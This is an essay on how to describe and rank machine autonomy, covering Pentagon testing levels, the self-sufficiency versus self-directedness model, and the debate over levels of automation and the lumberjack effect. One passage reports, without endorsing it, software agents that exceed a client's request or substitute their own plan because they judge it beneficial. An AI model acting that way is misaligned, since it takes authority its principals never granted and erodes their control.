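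Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was reorganizing the management of these weapons. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported in July that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that a memo had set deadlines for working out the plan. These changes concern who buys and commands autonomous systems and don't settle how to describe them, though a new command that draws on several services will clearly find shared terms useful.

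### Levels return, function by function

Levels came back openly outside official policy. In *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2021), Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, proposed grading each group of an aircraft's functions from 1 to 5. An aircraft might get a 4 for flying and a 2 for mission tasks, so one impressive function couldn't raise the whole aircraft's grade.

This design keeps levels but no longer assigns each machine a single one, so it partly avoids the Board's strongest objection. The same problem can reappear inside a group. For example, the drone's mission tasks include tracking a truck, which software does once the operator approves the target, and interpreting the video, which analysts do themselves. One grade for both would hide that difference. How much this matters depends on how finely the groups divide the work. *Beyond Pixie Dust* is only a proposal,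 and no program has to follow it.

The Pentagon's September 2025 guidebook carries more official weight, though it too is advice rather than a directive. In it, the Department of Defense describes three main "levels of autonomy" according to the person's role, and it recommends a different emphasis in testing for each:

- **Human in the loop:** the system makes a recommendation, and a person approves or rejects it. Testers should check whether the display gives that person enough information for a sound decision.
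- **Human on the loop:** the system acts while a person monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. Testers should check whether the system notices problems and raises the alarm, and whether the person then responds effectively.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts without oversight. Testers should check whether it makes accurate decisions and stays within what its commander intended.

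This is a good practical argument for keeping levels. Testers can use each level to identify a different likely failure, such as a confusing display or a missed alarm, and the Board's framework offers nothing as direct.

In the guidebook, the Department of Defense also avoids the mistake that most worried the Board. It accepts that one system may operate at all three levels at different times, and that different tasks may be at different levels at the same time. Its example is a ground vehicle that drives itself on clear roads. When the vehicle detects a construction crew ahead, it pulls over and signals a control room. A remote operator steers it through the single open lane, and then it resumes driving itself.

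A tester who labeled this vehicle "out of the loop" and tested it only on clear roads would miss the difficult part, when the vehicle has to recognize the crew, stop somewhere safe and give the operator a usable picture of the road. The guidebook tells testers to examine these transitions, including cases like the lost radio link in the drone example, where the system relies on a person to intervene and nobody does.

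The guidebook's advice on requirements is also close to the Board's. The Department of Defense recommends that program staff specify which decisions belong to the machine, describe what it should achieve before prescribing how, and use measurable goals where possible. The guidebook also includes certification by task among its methods, ten years after Bornstein's briefing described the study of task licenses. But its reference list does not include the Board's 2012 report, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence. Parasuraman and colleagues had been assigning levels stage by stage since 2000, and the Department could have learned from their work or from experience.

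Three levels also group very different roles together. The guidebook's examples of a human in the loop include both the pilot of a remotely operated vehicle and someone who receives recommendations from a decision aid, roles that Sheridan and Verplank would have put several steps apart. The broad category is adequate for choosing a type of test, but a designer still has to specify what the person sees, how long they have to respond, and what happens if they don't.

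The levels also describe only how much control people keep. The Department of Defense glossary, following a 2018 NASA presentation, defines autonomy as requiring both self-directedness and self-sufficiency. The three levels partly describe a system's self-directedness but indicate almost nothing about its self-sufficiency. An unsupervised supply truck has its human out of the loop whether or not it reaches the depot.

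## Is autonomy one property or two?

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argued in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) that the word "autonomy" covers both freedom from outside control and the ability to do a job. An unsupervised supply truck, for example, is free from outside control but may not be able to do its job. The paper lists the belief that autonomy has a single dimension as the first of seven myths that mislead designers.

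They distinguished self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, from self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. French speakers use the first sense when they call a person who can live independently *autonome*, and the phrase "autonomous region" uses the second. A person or region can have one without the other. A region can pass its own laws and still depend on the capital for most of its money, and a prisoner may be capable of living alone but not free to do so.

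The Defense Science Board had rejected discrete levels a year earlier but still described autonomy as a continuum. Bradshaw and colleagues praised the Board's report and went further, arguing that a useful description of a machine needs at least two dimensions.

The distinction wasn't new. The 2013 article cites *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2004), by Bradshaw and others, on the different meanings of "autonomy". Adjustable autonomy means changing how much a machine does on its own while it is working. People who want to do this soon need to distinguish permissions from capabilities, because an operator can change a permission in seconds but usually can't change a capability that fast.

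Five years before that, Falcone and Castelfranchi had written in their symposium paper *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* that autonomy has "at least two meanings". One was self-sufficiency, for which they cited a 1994 paper on networks of dependence. An agent is more autonomous from its client when it relies less on that client for the resources a task requires. The other was what the agent may decide. An agent with executive autonomy only carries out a plan that someone else has fully specified. With planning autonomy it chooses its own way to a given goal, and with goal autonomy it may have goals of its own. For a drone, these three kinds of autonomy might mean flying a list of waypoints, finding its own route to a bridge, and deciding whether the bridge is worth watching.

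### Capability without freedom, and the reverse

The main example in the 2013 article is the early NASA Mars rovers. They could do some things on their own, but failure would have been very expensive and NASA didn't fully trust them, so a sizeable team of engineers directed them closely and some of their capabilities went unused. This reduced the rovers' self-directedness without making their software less capable.

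Bradshaw and colleagues described this as under-reliance, which implies that the rovers could safely have done more. They gave no failure rates to support this, and NASA may have been right to be careful with machines nobody could go and repair. The example is good evidence that capability and freedom can differ, but weaker evidence that NASA chose the wrong balance.

The article names no machine with the opposite problem, but a robot vacuum could have it. Suppose its owner leaves it alone in a house with an open staircase that its sensors can't detect. Nobody controls the vacuum, so it has complete freedom to do its job, but it falls down the stairs before it can finish.

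Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, applied the distinction to a slightly altered version of level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, the level at which the person has a veto. They argued that such a machine has full autonomy in the sense of self-sufficiency, because it can do all the task work, but no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness, because the person directs and initiates the work. "No autonomy" seems too strong, since a level 6 machine doesn't wait for approval. But they were right that a number near the middle of the scale doesn't show how much of the work the machine can do.

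### Four regions and a diagonal

Bradshaw and colleagues drew a diagram with self-directedness on the vertical axis and self-sufficiency on the horizontal axis. Each corner has its own typical problem.

| Region | Self-directedness | Self-sufficiency | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden | Low | Low | People have to do or direct most of the work |
| Over-trust | High | Low | The machine acts freely in situations it can't handle |
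| Under-reliance | Low | High | People or policies stop the machine from doing things it can do |
| Not well understood | High | High | The machine is capable and free, but its partners can't follow what it is doing |

They described the designer's main challenge as moving up the 45-degree diagonal, from burden toward the opposite corner, while keeping capability and freedom in balance. If people always gave machines exactly as much freedom as their capabilities justified, every machine would lie on that diagonal, and a single number would be enough to specify its position. The case for two dimensions therefore depends on machines off the diagonal, such as the rovers and the vacuum.

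A remotely steered vehicle belongs in the burden category. Its lack of freedom suits its lack of ability, so nobody is misusing it, and reducing the operator's work requires a more capable vehicle. Vehicles in other categories can also take a lot of work to operate, as the rovers did when they kept a large team busy despite belonging in the under-reliance category.

Over-trust and under-reliance are the two kinds of mismatch, and they call for different remedies. An over-trusted machine needs closer control or better capabilities, while an under-used one may need only a change of policy, which is much cheaper than new software.

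Balance doesn't solve the problem in the **not well understood** corner. David Woods, who co-wrote the article, uses the phrase "strong silent automation" for capable machines that don't show people what they are doing, why, or when they will finish. The problem is worse if the machine also doesn't respond to direction when something goes wrong. In an earlier version of the diagram, in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) labeled this corner "opaque". They pointed out that opacity can include trouble predicting or directing a machine as well as trouble seeing information about it.

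Two robots could score equally high on self-sufficiency and self-directedness even if one announces its plans clearly and the other works in silence. The diagram's two axes don't capture that difference, which later became central to coactive design.

### Two machines that have no fixed ranking

In a hypothetical example, an engineer wants to combine self-sufficiency and self-directedness into one dimension, and scores two robots that inspect the same factory from 0 to 10 on each. System A can do nearly the whole inspection but must wait for approval at most steps, so it scores 8 for self-sufficiency and 3 for self-directedness. System B roams freely but often gets stuck, so it scores 4 for self-sufficiency and 7 for self-directedness.

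Neither system is higher on both properties, so any overall ranking depends on how the engineer combines the scores:

| Rule for combining the scores | System A | System B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.5 | 5.5 | Tie |
| 0.7 for self-sufficiency, 0.3 for self-directedness | 6.5 | 4.9 | A |
| 0.3 for self-sufficiency, 0.7 for self-directedness | 4.5 | 6.1 | B |
| The lower of the two scores | 3 | 4 | B |

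The last rule is one way to read the definition that the Pentagon's testers borrowed from Fong's *Autonomous Systems* (2018), an overview of NASA's work on autonomy. Because that definition requires both properties, a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. But Fong didn't propose this rule, and an engineer could equally well set a pass mark for each property. With a pass mark of 5, neither robot would count as autonomous.

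The tie at 5.5 is the most misleading result because the average hides that the two robots need opposite treatment. System A's self-sufficiency is 5 points above its self-directedness, which suggests under-reliance. System B's self-sufficiency is 3 points below its self-directedness, which suggests over-trust. An operator should consider relaxing the approval rules for A, and either tightening control of B or improving its ability to get unstuck.

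The subtraction also assumes, without justification, that a point of ability corresponds to a point of freedom. If the engineer used a more generous scale for freedom, on which A scored 8 instead of 3, the mismatch would disappear without any change in the robot or its rules. The right balance also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Close supervision of A might be sensible in a nuclear plant but wasteful in a furniture warehouse. Bradshaw and colleagues recognized that balance depends on the situation, but their diagonal leaves out the harm from errors.

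A safer method is to make two lists, one of the jobs a robot can do reliably enough and one of the jobs it may do without asking. Jobs only on the first list are cases of under-reliance, and jobs only on the second are cases of over-trust. For example, a robot might climb stairs reliably but have to ask first. The same robot might be allowed to turn valves without asking, even though it often damages them. It would belong in two regions of the diagram, which a single point can't show.

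### Self-sufficient at what?

Bradshaw and colleagues wrote that self-sufficiency is always relative to a situation. Their example was the thermostat, which has a high degree of both properties at its one small task, but a typical home thermostat wouldn't work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A self-sufficiency score of 8 therefore means little unless the job is specified.

Johnson and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2011 about the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars. A car that could complete the course on its own was fully autonomous at that task, but it might have been far from autonomous at going to the store for groceries. Some unsuccessful cars could follow a road but couldn't deal with traffic. They would have been fully autonomous too if the task had been only to drive on an empty road, as almost any machine is when its task is small enough.

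Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, built the task into a formal definition. It starts with a task environment, which consists of the possible states of the world, the starting states, the goal states, the way the world changes over time, and a time limit. The definition then uses three quantities:

- **Behavior potential, BP(R):** all the paths through those states that robot R's algorithm can produce within the time limit, from any state.
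- **Success potential, SP(R):** the paths among these that pass through a goal state.
- **Fulfillment:** the size of the success potential divided by the size of the behavior potential, or |SP(R)| / |BP(R)|.

A fulfillment of 1 means the robot always succeeds without help. In their example, a thermostat controls an air conditioner in a room that may start at any temperature from −30°C to 30°C. The goal is to bring the room to the chosen temperature or below within 20 minutes. If the air conditioner is powerful enough, the thermostat's fulfillment is 1.

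Reversing the goal greatly lowers the thermostat's fulfillment, even though the device is unchanged. Suppose the chosen temperature is 20°C, the air outside is colder, and the goal is now for the room to be at 20°C or above at some point. The room has no heater, so the thermostat succeeds only when the room starts between 20°C and 30°C. If every starting temperature counts equally, its fulfillment drops to 10/60, or about 0.17.

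Even for one task, fulfillment doesn't capture everything people mean by capability. Goodrich and colleagues noted that the thermostat needs no human input but can't do many interesting things, because its behavior potential is small. They therefore treated the size of the success potential as a separate indicator of capability. A drone that completes 95% of a wide range of difficult flights would rank below the thermostat on fulfillment but could rank far above it on success potential. So their formal definition also produces more than one ranking, even before anyone considers permission.

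The diagram is therefore easiest to defend when drawn separately for each task and situation. A robot can then move from one region to another while its software and permissions stay the same. For example, a rover that handles firm ground well may enter soft sand with the same freedom to drive. Its self-sufficiency drops, so its operators are now over-trusting it, perhaps before they know about the sand.

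### Is self-directedness a permission or an ability?

If NASA lets a rover drive farther without approval, the rover becomes more self-directed even though its hardware and software haven't changed. This makes self-directedness look like a permission. Bradshaw and colleagues encouraged that reading by stressing that only people decide how to delegate authority to machines, and that people hold only other people responsible for the consequences.

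Fong used "self-directedness" differently. In the NASA overview, a system needs self-directedness to achieve goals, and automation lacks it because it depends on commands such as a pre-planned set of instructions. This makes self-directedness an ability to choose what to do. A rover that can plan its own route but has orders not to is self-directed if the word means ability, but not if it means permission.

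Permission to choose and the ability to choose don't entail each other, but they are connected, because how much freedom a machine can use depends partly on its capabilities. Falcone and Castelfranchi defined planning autonomy by what an agent "is allowed" to do, but that permission makes no difference unless the agent has some skill at planning.

A machine can also have freedom that nobody meant to give it. Falcone and Castelfranchi discussed software agents that do more than a client asked, or substitute a different plan, because they calculate that the client will benefit. The client may object because the change interferes with somebody else's part of the work, or because the agent wasn't entitled to make it. The drone with a failed radio link is another case, because its crew can't intervene even if the rules allow them to. "Freedom from outside control" can mean either that a machine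 is permitted to act on its own or that nobody is able to intervene, and a safety reviewer would want to know which one applies.

Experts who accept the distinction have also disagreed about which side goal generation belongs on. Michael Luck and colleagues defined autonomy as an agent's ability to generate its own goals. Bradshaw and colleagues classed this as self-sufficiency, on the grounds that it describes the machine in absolute terms rather than in relation to others. Falcone and Castelfranchi put goal autonomy on the other side, with what an agent may decide. Their choice seems better, because a machine that generates its own goals may be unable to achieve any of them.

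Fulfillment can't separate ability from permission either. Suppose a camera can find and photograph every truck on a road but has to wait for an operator's approval. If no operator answers within the time limit, every attempt fails and fulfillment is 0. Removing the approval step could raise it to 1 without making the camera any better at finding trucks. Fulfillment also changes if the engineer counts an operator who always approves as part of the environment. Goodrich and colleagues observed that Sheridan's levels have roughly the opposite limitation, because they describe who may start, stop or interrupt the work and presuppose that the machine can do it.

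### Are two dimensions enough?

Bradshaw and colleagues claimed only that autonomy has at least two dimensions, and other researchers have found more. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed 500 papers from four leading publication venues. Of these, 238 used autonomy only as a label, as in "autonomous robot". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and about three-quarters of those (178) used the degree to which a robot runs without an operator's involvement, so one dimension was still the usual choice a decade after the "myths" article.

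Kim and colleagues suggested that treating autonomy as one property may cause confusion in experiments. One study found that people trusted a robot more when it had greater autonomy, and another found that they trusted it less. Both results could be right, because the first study seems to have measured how little a human intervened, and the second how sophisticated the robot's thinking appeared.

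Their own taxonomy has six forms of autonomy, and their main diagram uses different axes from those of Bradshaw and colleagues. One axis measures how little a human operator is involved while the robot runs, and the other measures how much the robot itself pursues goals. The diagram can therefore represent a drone swarm in which both the human and the robots do a lot, unlike a scale that treats control as a fixed total. But the axes describe what happens during operation, not what the robot could do if people let it. A capable rover under tight control could appear in the same place as a simple remote-controlled cart, whereas the diagram in the "myths" article separates them.

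Philosophers have proposed other dimensions. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler describes an account by Margaret Boden, who asks how far an agent's own experience has shaped its behavior, how far its mechanisms organized themselves rather than being designed from outside, and how far it can reflect on and change those mechanisms. Wheeler treats these as three axes of an "autonomy space" and argues that a fully autonomous agent would also have to form and revise its own plan of life. None of the three axes measures whether a machine can complete a task or has permission to attempt it.

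Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, listed more kinds of autonomy, including independence from others and autonomy over goals, norms and control. They held that an agent is autonomous from someone or something in particular, with respect to a goal and a resource it needs. They also argued that joining a group can reduce an agent's autonomy in some ways and increase it in others, by giving it new powers and resources.

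Each added dimension makes it harder to rank machines overall. Suppose two machines have random, independent scores with no ties. The chance that one of them outscores the other on every dimension is 1/2 with two dimensions, 1/4 with three and 1/32 with six. Real scores are probably related, so the true chances may be higher, but a long list of dimensions still won't give an official a simple ranking.

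The number of dimensions worth keeping depends on the decision. Boden's questions matter to a philosopher asking whether a machine could govern itself at all. Engineers on a rover team can ignore them when deciding how far to let the rover drive, as long as they know what it can do on that ground and the consequences of a mistake.

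## Do the objections to ranked levels survive the replies?

An engineer can rank a single function, such as pointing a camera, from manual to automatic even if autonomy has at least two dimensions. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore treated levels as a separate mistake from the assumption of a single dimension. The second of their seven myths is that levels give a useful scientific basis for development roadmaps. They raised seven objections beyond those of the Defense Science Board.

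Three of the objections concern the ordering itself:

- Levels treat very different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as equivalent.
- Levels aren't consistently ordinal, because it is sometimes unclear which of two actions ranks higher.
- Autonomy depends on the task, the goals and the context, so nobody can automate a function well without understanding them.

The other four concern what happens when designers use levels:

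- Levels encourage oversimplified thinking, such as treating simultaneous activities as a sequence.
- They neglect teamwork between people and machines.
- They aren't human-centered.
- They give designers too little guidance, especially on turning a study of people's work into software.

Most of these objections take up only a few sentences in the paper, so a fair test has to include the longer arguments that came later. The main exchange took place in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber's lead article defended a revised version of levels, and other specialists, including Sheridan and Endsley, replied. They mostly wrote "levels of automation" rather than "levels of autonomy", but meant the same kind of list.

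### Can anyone put the levels in order?

Several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy, then abandoned the ranking. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the autothrottle, the flight director (which displays steering cues) and the flight management system independently, so the airlines ended up letting them use whatever combination suited the situation. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning's reply to Kaber, quotes a 2013 report on this from a working group advising US aviation regulators.

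Many combinations of those four features can't be clearly ranked against each other. If each feature can be on or off, there are 16 combinations and 120 pairs. One combination clearly ranks above another if it has all the same features and at least one more, as autopilot with autothrottle ranks above autopilot alone. That rule settles 65 pairs. In the other 55, such as autopilot alone and autothrottle alone, each combination has a feature the other lacks, so the rule doesn't rank either one higher. Real cockpits don't allow every combination, so the exact numbers will differ, but the problem remains.

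Defenders of levels can rank only the cases that have a clear order. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues did this in 2014 when they combined the results of earlier experiments on automation. They used the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues (acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding and acting). A system counted as more automated if it had a higher level at the same stage, automated a later stage at the same level, or had both a higher level and a later stage.

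They declined to rank a higher level of automation at an early stage against a lower level at a later one. Suppose one hospital system diagnoses patients by itself but leaves treatment to a doctor, while another leaves diagnosis to the doctor and suggests a treatment. They would count neither system as more automated. None of the experiments they collected required such a comparison.

Anyone who gives this response has to accept most of what Bradshaw and colleagues claimed about ordering. A rule that leaves some pairs unranked can't be used to chart every aircraft on one line. Ranking later stages higher is also a convention, since choosing a treatment isn't obviously "more" automation than making the diagnosis it depends on. But a researcher can compare two versions of one system without the convention or a complete ranking if the second version does everything the first does and more.

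Even clearly ordered levels can misrepresent who is in control. When two airliners get too close, collision-avoidance software instructs the pilots to climb or descend, and in many aircraft they fly the maneuver by hand. This is about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, where the computer selects an action and the person may or may not do it. But procedures require pilots to follow the instruction unless doing so would be dangerous, so the software has much more control than level 4 suggests.

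The complaint about different kinds of work is partly aimed at the substitution myth, the assumption that a machine can take over a person's task without changing the rest of the work. Bradshaw and colleagues gave the example of writing an essay on a computer instead of with a pencil, which can be faster until the power goes out and requires different skills. Parasuraman and colleagues had rejected the same assumption in 2000, so using levels doesn't commit anyone to it. The complaint is still a good reason not to give a whole machine one rating, because doing so treats automated landing and automated video analysis as interchangeable. It doesn't rule out using levels to compare two ways of approving a camera target.

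The remaining objection concerns context, and Neelam Naikar made a more specific version of it in the special issue. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, summarized it as the objection that levels describe who does what, but not who *can* do what when circumstances change. In the armed drone example, the crew could know that analysts on the ground watch the video without knowing whether software could take over if the radio link failed.

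Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, treats the level as a setting that designers choose for each function and can change over time. Her options range from fully manual control through help with carrying out actions, help with decisions, and supervisory control to full automation. The National Academies, in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), also held that levels can change during operation and are central to design decisions. Their discussion reprints a 1996 diagram of Endsley's, so this support isn't entirely independent.

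Changing a machine's autonomy level answers the objection that levels are static, but a buyer still can't tell whether the machine can cope with fog or an unfamiliar kind of target. The context objection therefore holds against any rating meant to stay with a machine from one job to the next, whether the rating covers one function or all of them.

### Do levels help designers?

Kaber accepted much of the criticism. He acknowledged that experiments on levels had produced conflicting results. In a passage that Jamieson and Skraaning quoted, he wrote that descriptions of levels "have little import in terms of systems design" if researchers can't connect them to observed performance. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, his article listed other complaints, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for outcomes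 and that they address the wrong design question.

His remedy was to describe, for each level, how people are likely to perform, how hard they will have to work and how well they will understand the situation, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. At level 3 of the car industry's scale, for example, the car drives itself under certain conditions. He thought the driver at that level should be more involved in navigation and in monitoring the road and the system than the industry's definition requires.

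Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone would ever collect the necessary data. In 1951, researchers had called for data comparing human and machine performance. In 1985, one of their successors wrote that the data still didn't exist and probably never would. Jamieson and Skraaning saw no sign that this had changed, and they doubted that finer levels would predict any better.

Kaber also argued that levels are useful and that designers shouldn't discard them until they have a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts poorly isn't useful, and that waiting for a replacement makes it harder to find one. Their reply holds for levels used to make predictions. But engineers also need phrases like "the computer waits for approval" to specify what a system does, which involves no prediction.

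As evidence from practice, they described a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling. Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the drilling services company Schlumberger, went through two lists of levels and asked whether anyone found the concept useful. Nobody said yes. When Jamieson asked whether he had understood, Chapman replied that the concept wasn't "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. One question at one workshop is weak evidence, although the industry group behind it had been reviewing the idea for five or six meetings and would presumably have welcomed a tool that worked.

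In their own experience with plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they needed to know whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with a single agent representing them all, and whether one crew member should communicate with the software privately or the whole crew should be able to follow the exchange. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels. This isn't surprising, because the two options in each case could have identical levels for every function.

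Sheridan was even more pessimistic, arguing that a science of function allocation for system design "may be an unachievable objective" and that the design of large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. If he is right, designers can't expect much guidance from levels or a formula from any rival method. Mary Cummings, by contrast, thought she had a better approach. In Kaber's summary, she saw levels as useful only for classifying systems and wanted designers to ask what kind of expertise a task requires and how uncertain its conditions are.

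Responses to the complaint about oversimplified thinking were more divided. According to Kaber, Christopher Miller held that breaking a complex problem into levels can reveal some of the causal links between automation and human performance but also loses details a designer needs. Any simplification does both, so to show that levels are harmful, Bradshaw and colleagues would have needed evidence that designers who use them make worse decisions than designers who use some other simplification, and they didn't offer any.

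Miller was especially interested in how people and machines negotiate. If they divide up tasks as they go, they need compatible ideas of what the job involves. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich continued the argument of the "myths" paper by proposing coactive design as a way to decide what to automate. John Lee wanted designers to consider the whole network of people and machines in a setting, rather than "fine-tuning the single perspective of 'who does what.'"

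The critics all identified something that levels leave out, such as whether a drone shows its operator why it picked a target. But designers can add what is missing. In 2019, Kaber proposed using levels when a team first sketches a system, then coactive design from the detailed design stage onward. In 2026, van Tuijn and colleagues combined levels with team design patterns, which are diagrams of how people and machines share roles and coordinate.

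The objection that levels aren't human-centered is weaker. Bradshaw and colleagues argued that if levels were human-centered, people wouldn't have to keep repeating that technology should be usable, useful, understandable and observable. Nearly every engineering quantity fails that test. A forklift's speed limit, for example, isn't expected to ensure that the driver can read the dashboard. The "myths" paper itself quotes a survey of human-robot interaction that called levels "perhaps the most strongly human-centered application of the concept of autonomy". Endsley took a more moderate position in the special issue. She found levels useful but wanted a broader model of how people oversee machines that included both the level and the interface as variables.

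### The taller the tree, the harder it falls

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the concept as the basis of a model that researchers could simplify or elaborate to meet some of Kaber's concerns. The model makes a prediction, which Wickens calls the lumberjack effect. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but it makes performance worse when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), illustrated it with software that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. Surgeons with the more automated version should work faster and more accurately until the software makes an error, and then they should do worse than surgeons who had less help. (DOA stands for "degree of automation", which combines level and stage.)

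The main evidence is the 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of these reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, with ties wherever a difference wasn't statistically significant. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed.

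Tau compares every pair of conditions. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order on both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, then divided by the total number of pairs. Three conditions make three pairs, so if two agree and one disagrees, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A tau of +1 means the measure rose at every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell at every step.

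| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Operators' own ratings of workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit for routine work is the firmest result. It appeared in 12 of the 16 experiments, and only one showed the opposite trend. The harm after a failure appeared in five of nine. The workload result didn't reach the researchers' own threshold for statistical significance. Tau also shows only how consistent a trend is, so an average of +0.51 could come from small improvements or large ones.

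Onnasch and colleagues looked separately at six experiments in which the automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. The trade-off looked much steeper in these experiments, with an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. They suggested that people who no longer choose actions lose track of the situation, and recommended keeping operators involved in decisions wherever they may have to take over. This design advice came from research on levels, so it partly answers the complaint that levels give no guidance.

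But the −0.90 is based on only two of the six experiments, because the others didn't measure performance after a failure. The two had taus of −1 and −0.82, and the same three researchers ran both. Two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The finding also supports one of the objections. If moving from analysis to choosing actions matters more than other steps, then different kinds of work aren't equivalent, and a designer needs to know which stage the software has taken over as well as how automated the system is.

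The meta-analysis is also evidence against another popular idea, that intermediate levels are best. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation below which operators get the benefits without added risk, and each increase seemed to add some.

### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning picked out the other four and found no clear pattern.

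| Participants | Tau for routine performance | Tau after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their expertise | −0.82 | Not available |
| Active-duty military personnel in a futuristic scenario | 0 | Not available |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | Not available |

The average for routine performance in these four experiments is about +0.05, compared with +0.66 in the 12 student experiments that measured it. Four experiments are too few to show that professionals differ from students. The zeros could also be misleading, because the ranking method gives a zero whenever a study finds no significant difference, even if the study was too small to detect one. The more serious problem is that only one experiment with working professionals measured what happened after the automation failed (last column), and it found no effect.

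*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning had reasons to expect a negative result. In a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they had described four studies as their "road to disillusionment" and listed seven simulator experiments run between 1997 and 2004.

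In the nuclear experiment, software helped crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. The crews worked manually and with three degrees of automation, and at some point a valve failed to close. Higher degrees of automation didn't make the crews significantly worse at dealing with the valve, and they had a large positive effect on the crews' situation awareness. In their 2018 reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning had reported what appears to be the same result, with the degree of automation accounting for about 30% of the variation that other factors in the analysis didn't explain. They concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

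Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't tested the model properly, mainly because the simulated fault was in a valve, not in the automation. The lumberjack effect concerns people who rely on automation that then stops working or gives bad advice. In the simulator the software kept working, so it could well have helped the crews handle the fault.

They made four other criticisms. Jamieson and Skraaning had no measure of routine performance, so they couldn't compare it with performance after a failure. Their test of awareness checked whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators did rate themselves as more out of touch at higher degrees of automation, as the model predicts. Finally, the experiment may have been too small, with eight crews in each condition.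 When a comparison involves only eight crews, the difference must exceed one standard deviation to have an 80% chance of reaching significance.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) that the critique had misrepresented their work on one point, and they stood by their conclusions. But the criticism about the valve seems right. The experiment suggests that reliable software doesn't leave trained crews helpless when the plant itself develops a fault, but it doesn't show how crews would cope with faulty software. Wickens and colleagues agreed that the meta-analysis included too few real operators and called its application to complex workplaces an open question.

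The evidence on awareness is particularly fragile. Jamieson and Skraaning converted their awareness result into a tau of +1. Adding it to the 11 experiments in the meta-analysis moves the average from −0.29 to −0.19 and raises the one-tailed p-value from about 0.05 to about 0.17, so the effect is no longer significant. Wickens and colleagues would object to adding it because they reject the measure. Still, a finding that loses significance when one study is added is a weak basis for design rules. The routine benefit is much more robust, since adding another result of zero only lowers its average from +0.51 to +0.48.

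Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, also found benefits in a complex control setting. Workload fell as the level of automation rose, during both normal and disrupted work, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level. Because a disruption to the work isn't necessarily a failure of the automation, these results are stronger evidence that high automation helps when it works than that it makes failures worse.

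How bad a failure will be probably depends on more than the degree of automation. In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens argued that transparency, which helps people stay aware of the situation, can reduce the harm. The meta-analysis found no such benefit from better displays, but it included too few studies to rule one out. If Wickens is right, failures can be much worse in one system than in another at the same level, and a designer can't tell from the level alone which system is safer.

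Later work hasn't settled the matter. In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson published a classification of automation failures, based on several airline accidents, that addresses what has to fail for a fair test. In June 2026, *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* described the lumberjack effect as established only in trained operators working in bounded domains. "Trained" overstates their preparation, since many of them were students with a few hours of practice.

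### What a level can still measure

Together, the objections about different kinds of work, inconsistent ordering and context rule out a single rating for a whole machine, because such a rating would need one rule for weighing the machine's functions on every mission. Onnasch and colleagues got their results by leaving the doubtful cases unranked.

The objections about simplification, teamwork, human-centeredness and guidance are reasons for a designer not to rely on levels alone, but they don't show that levels are false. They apply just as much when each function has its own level.

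None of the seven objections prevents a researcher from using levels as an experimental variable for one function. For example, an experiment could compare a drone camera that needs approval before it points at a target with one that proceeds unless the operator objects. These are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, and their order is clear. The researcher would keep the drone, the display and the software's error rate the same, and count how many trucks each operator finds in an hour. The researcher would then have the software lock onto the wrong truck without warning, and time how long the operator takes to notice.

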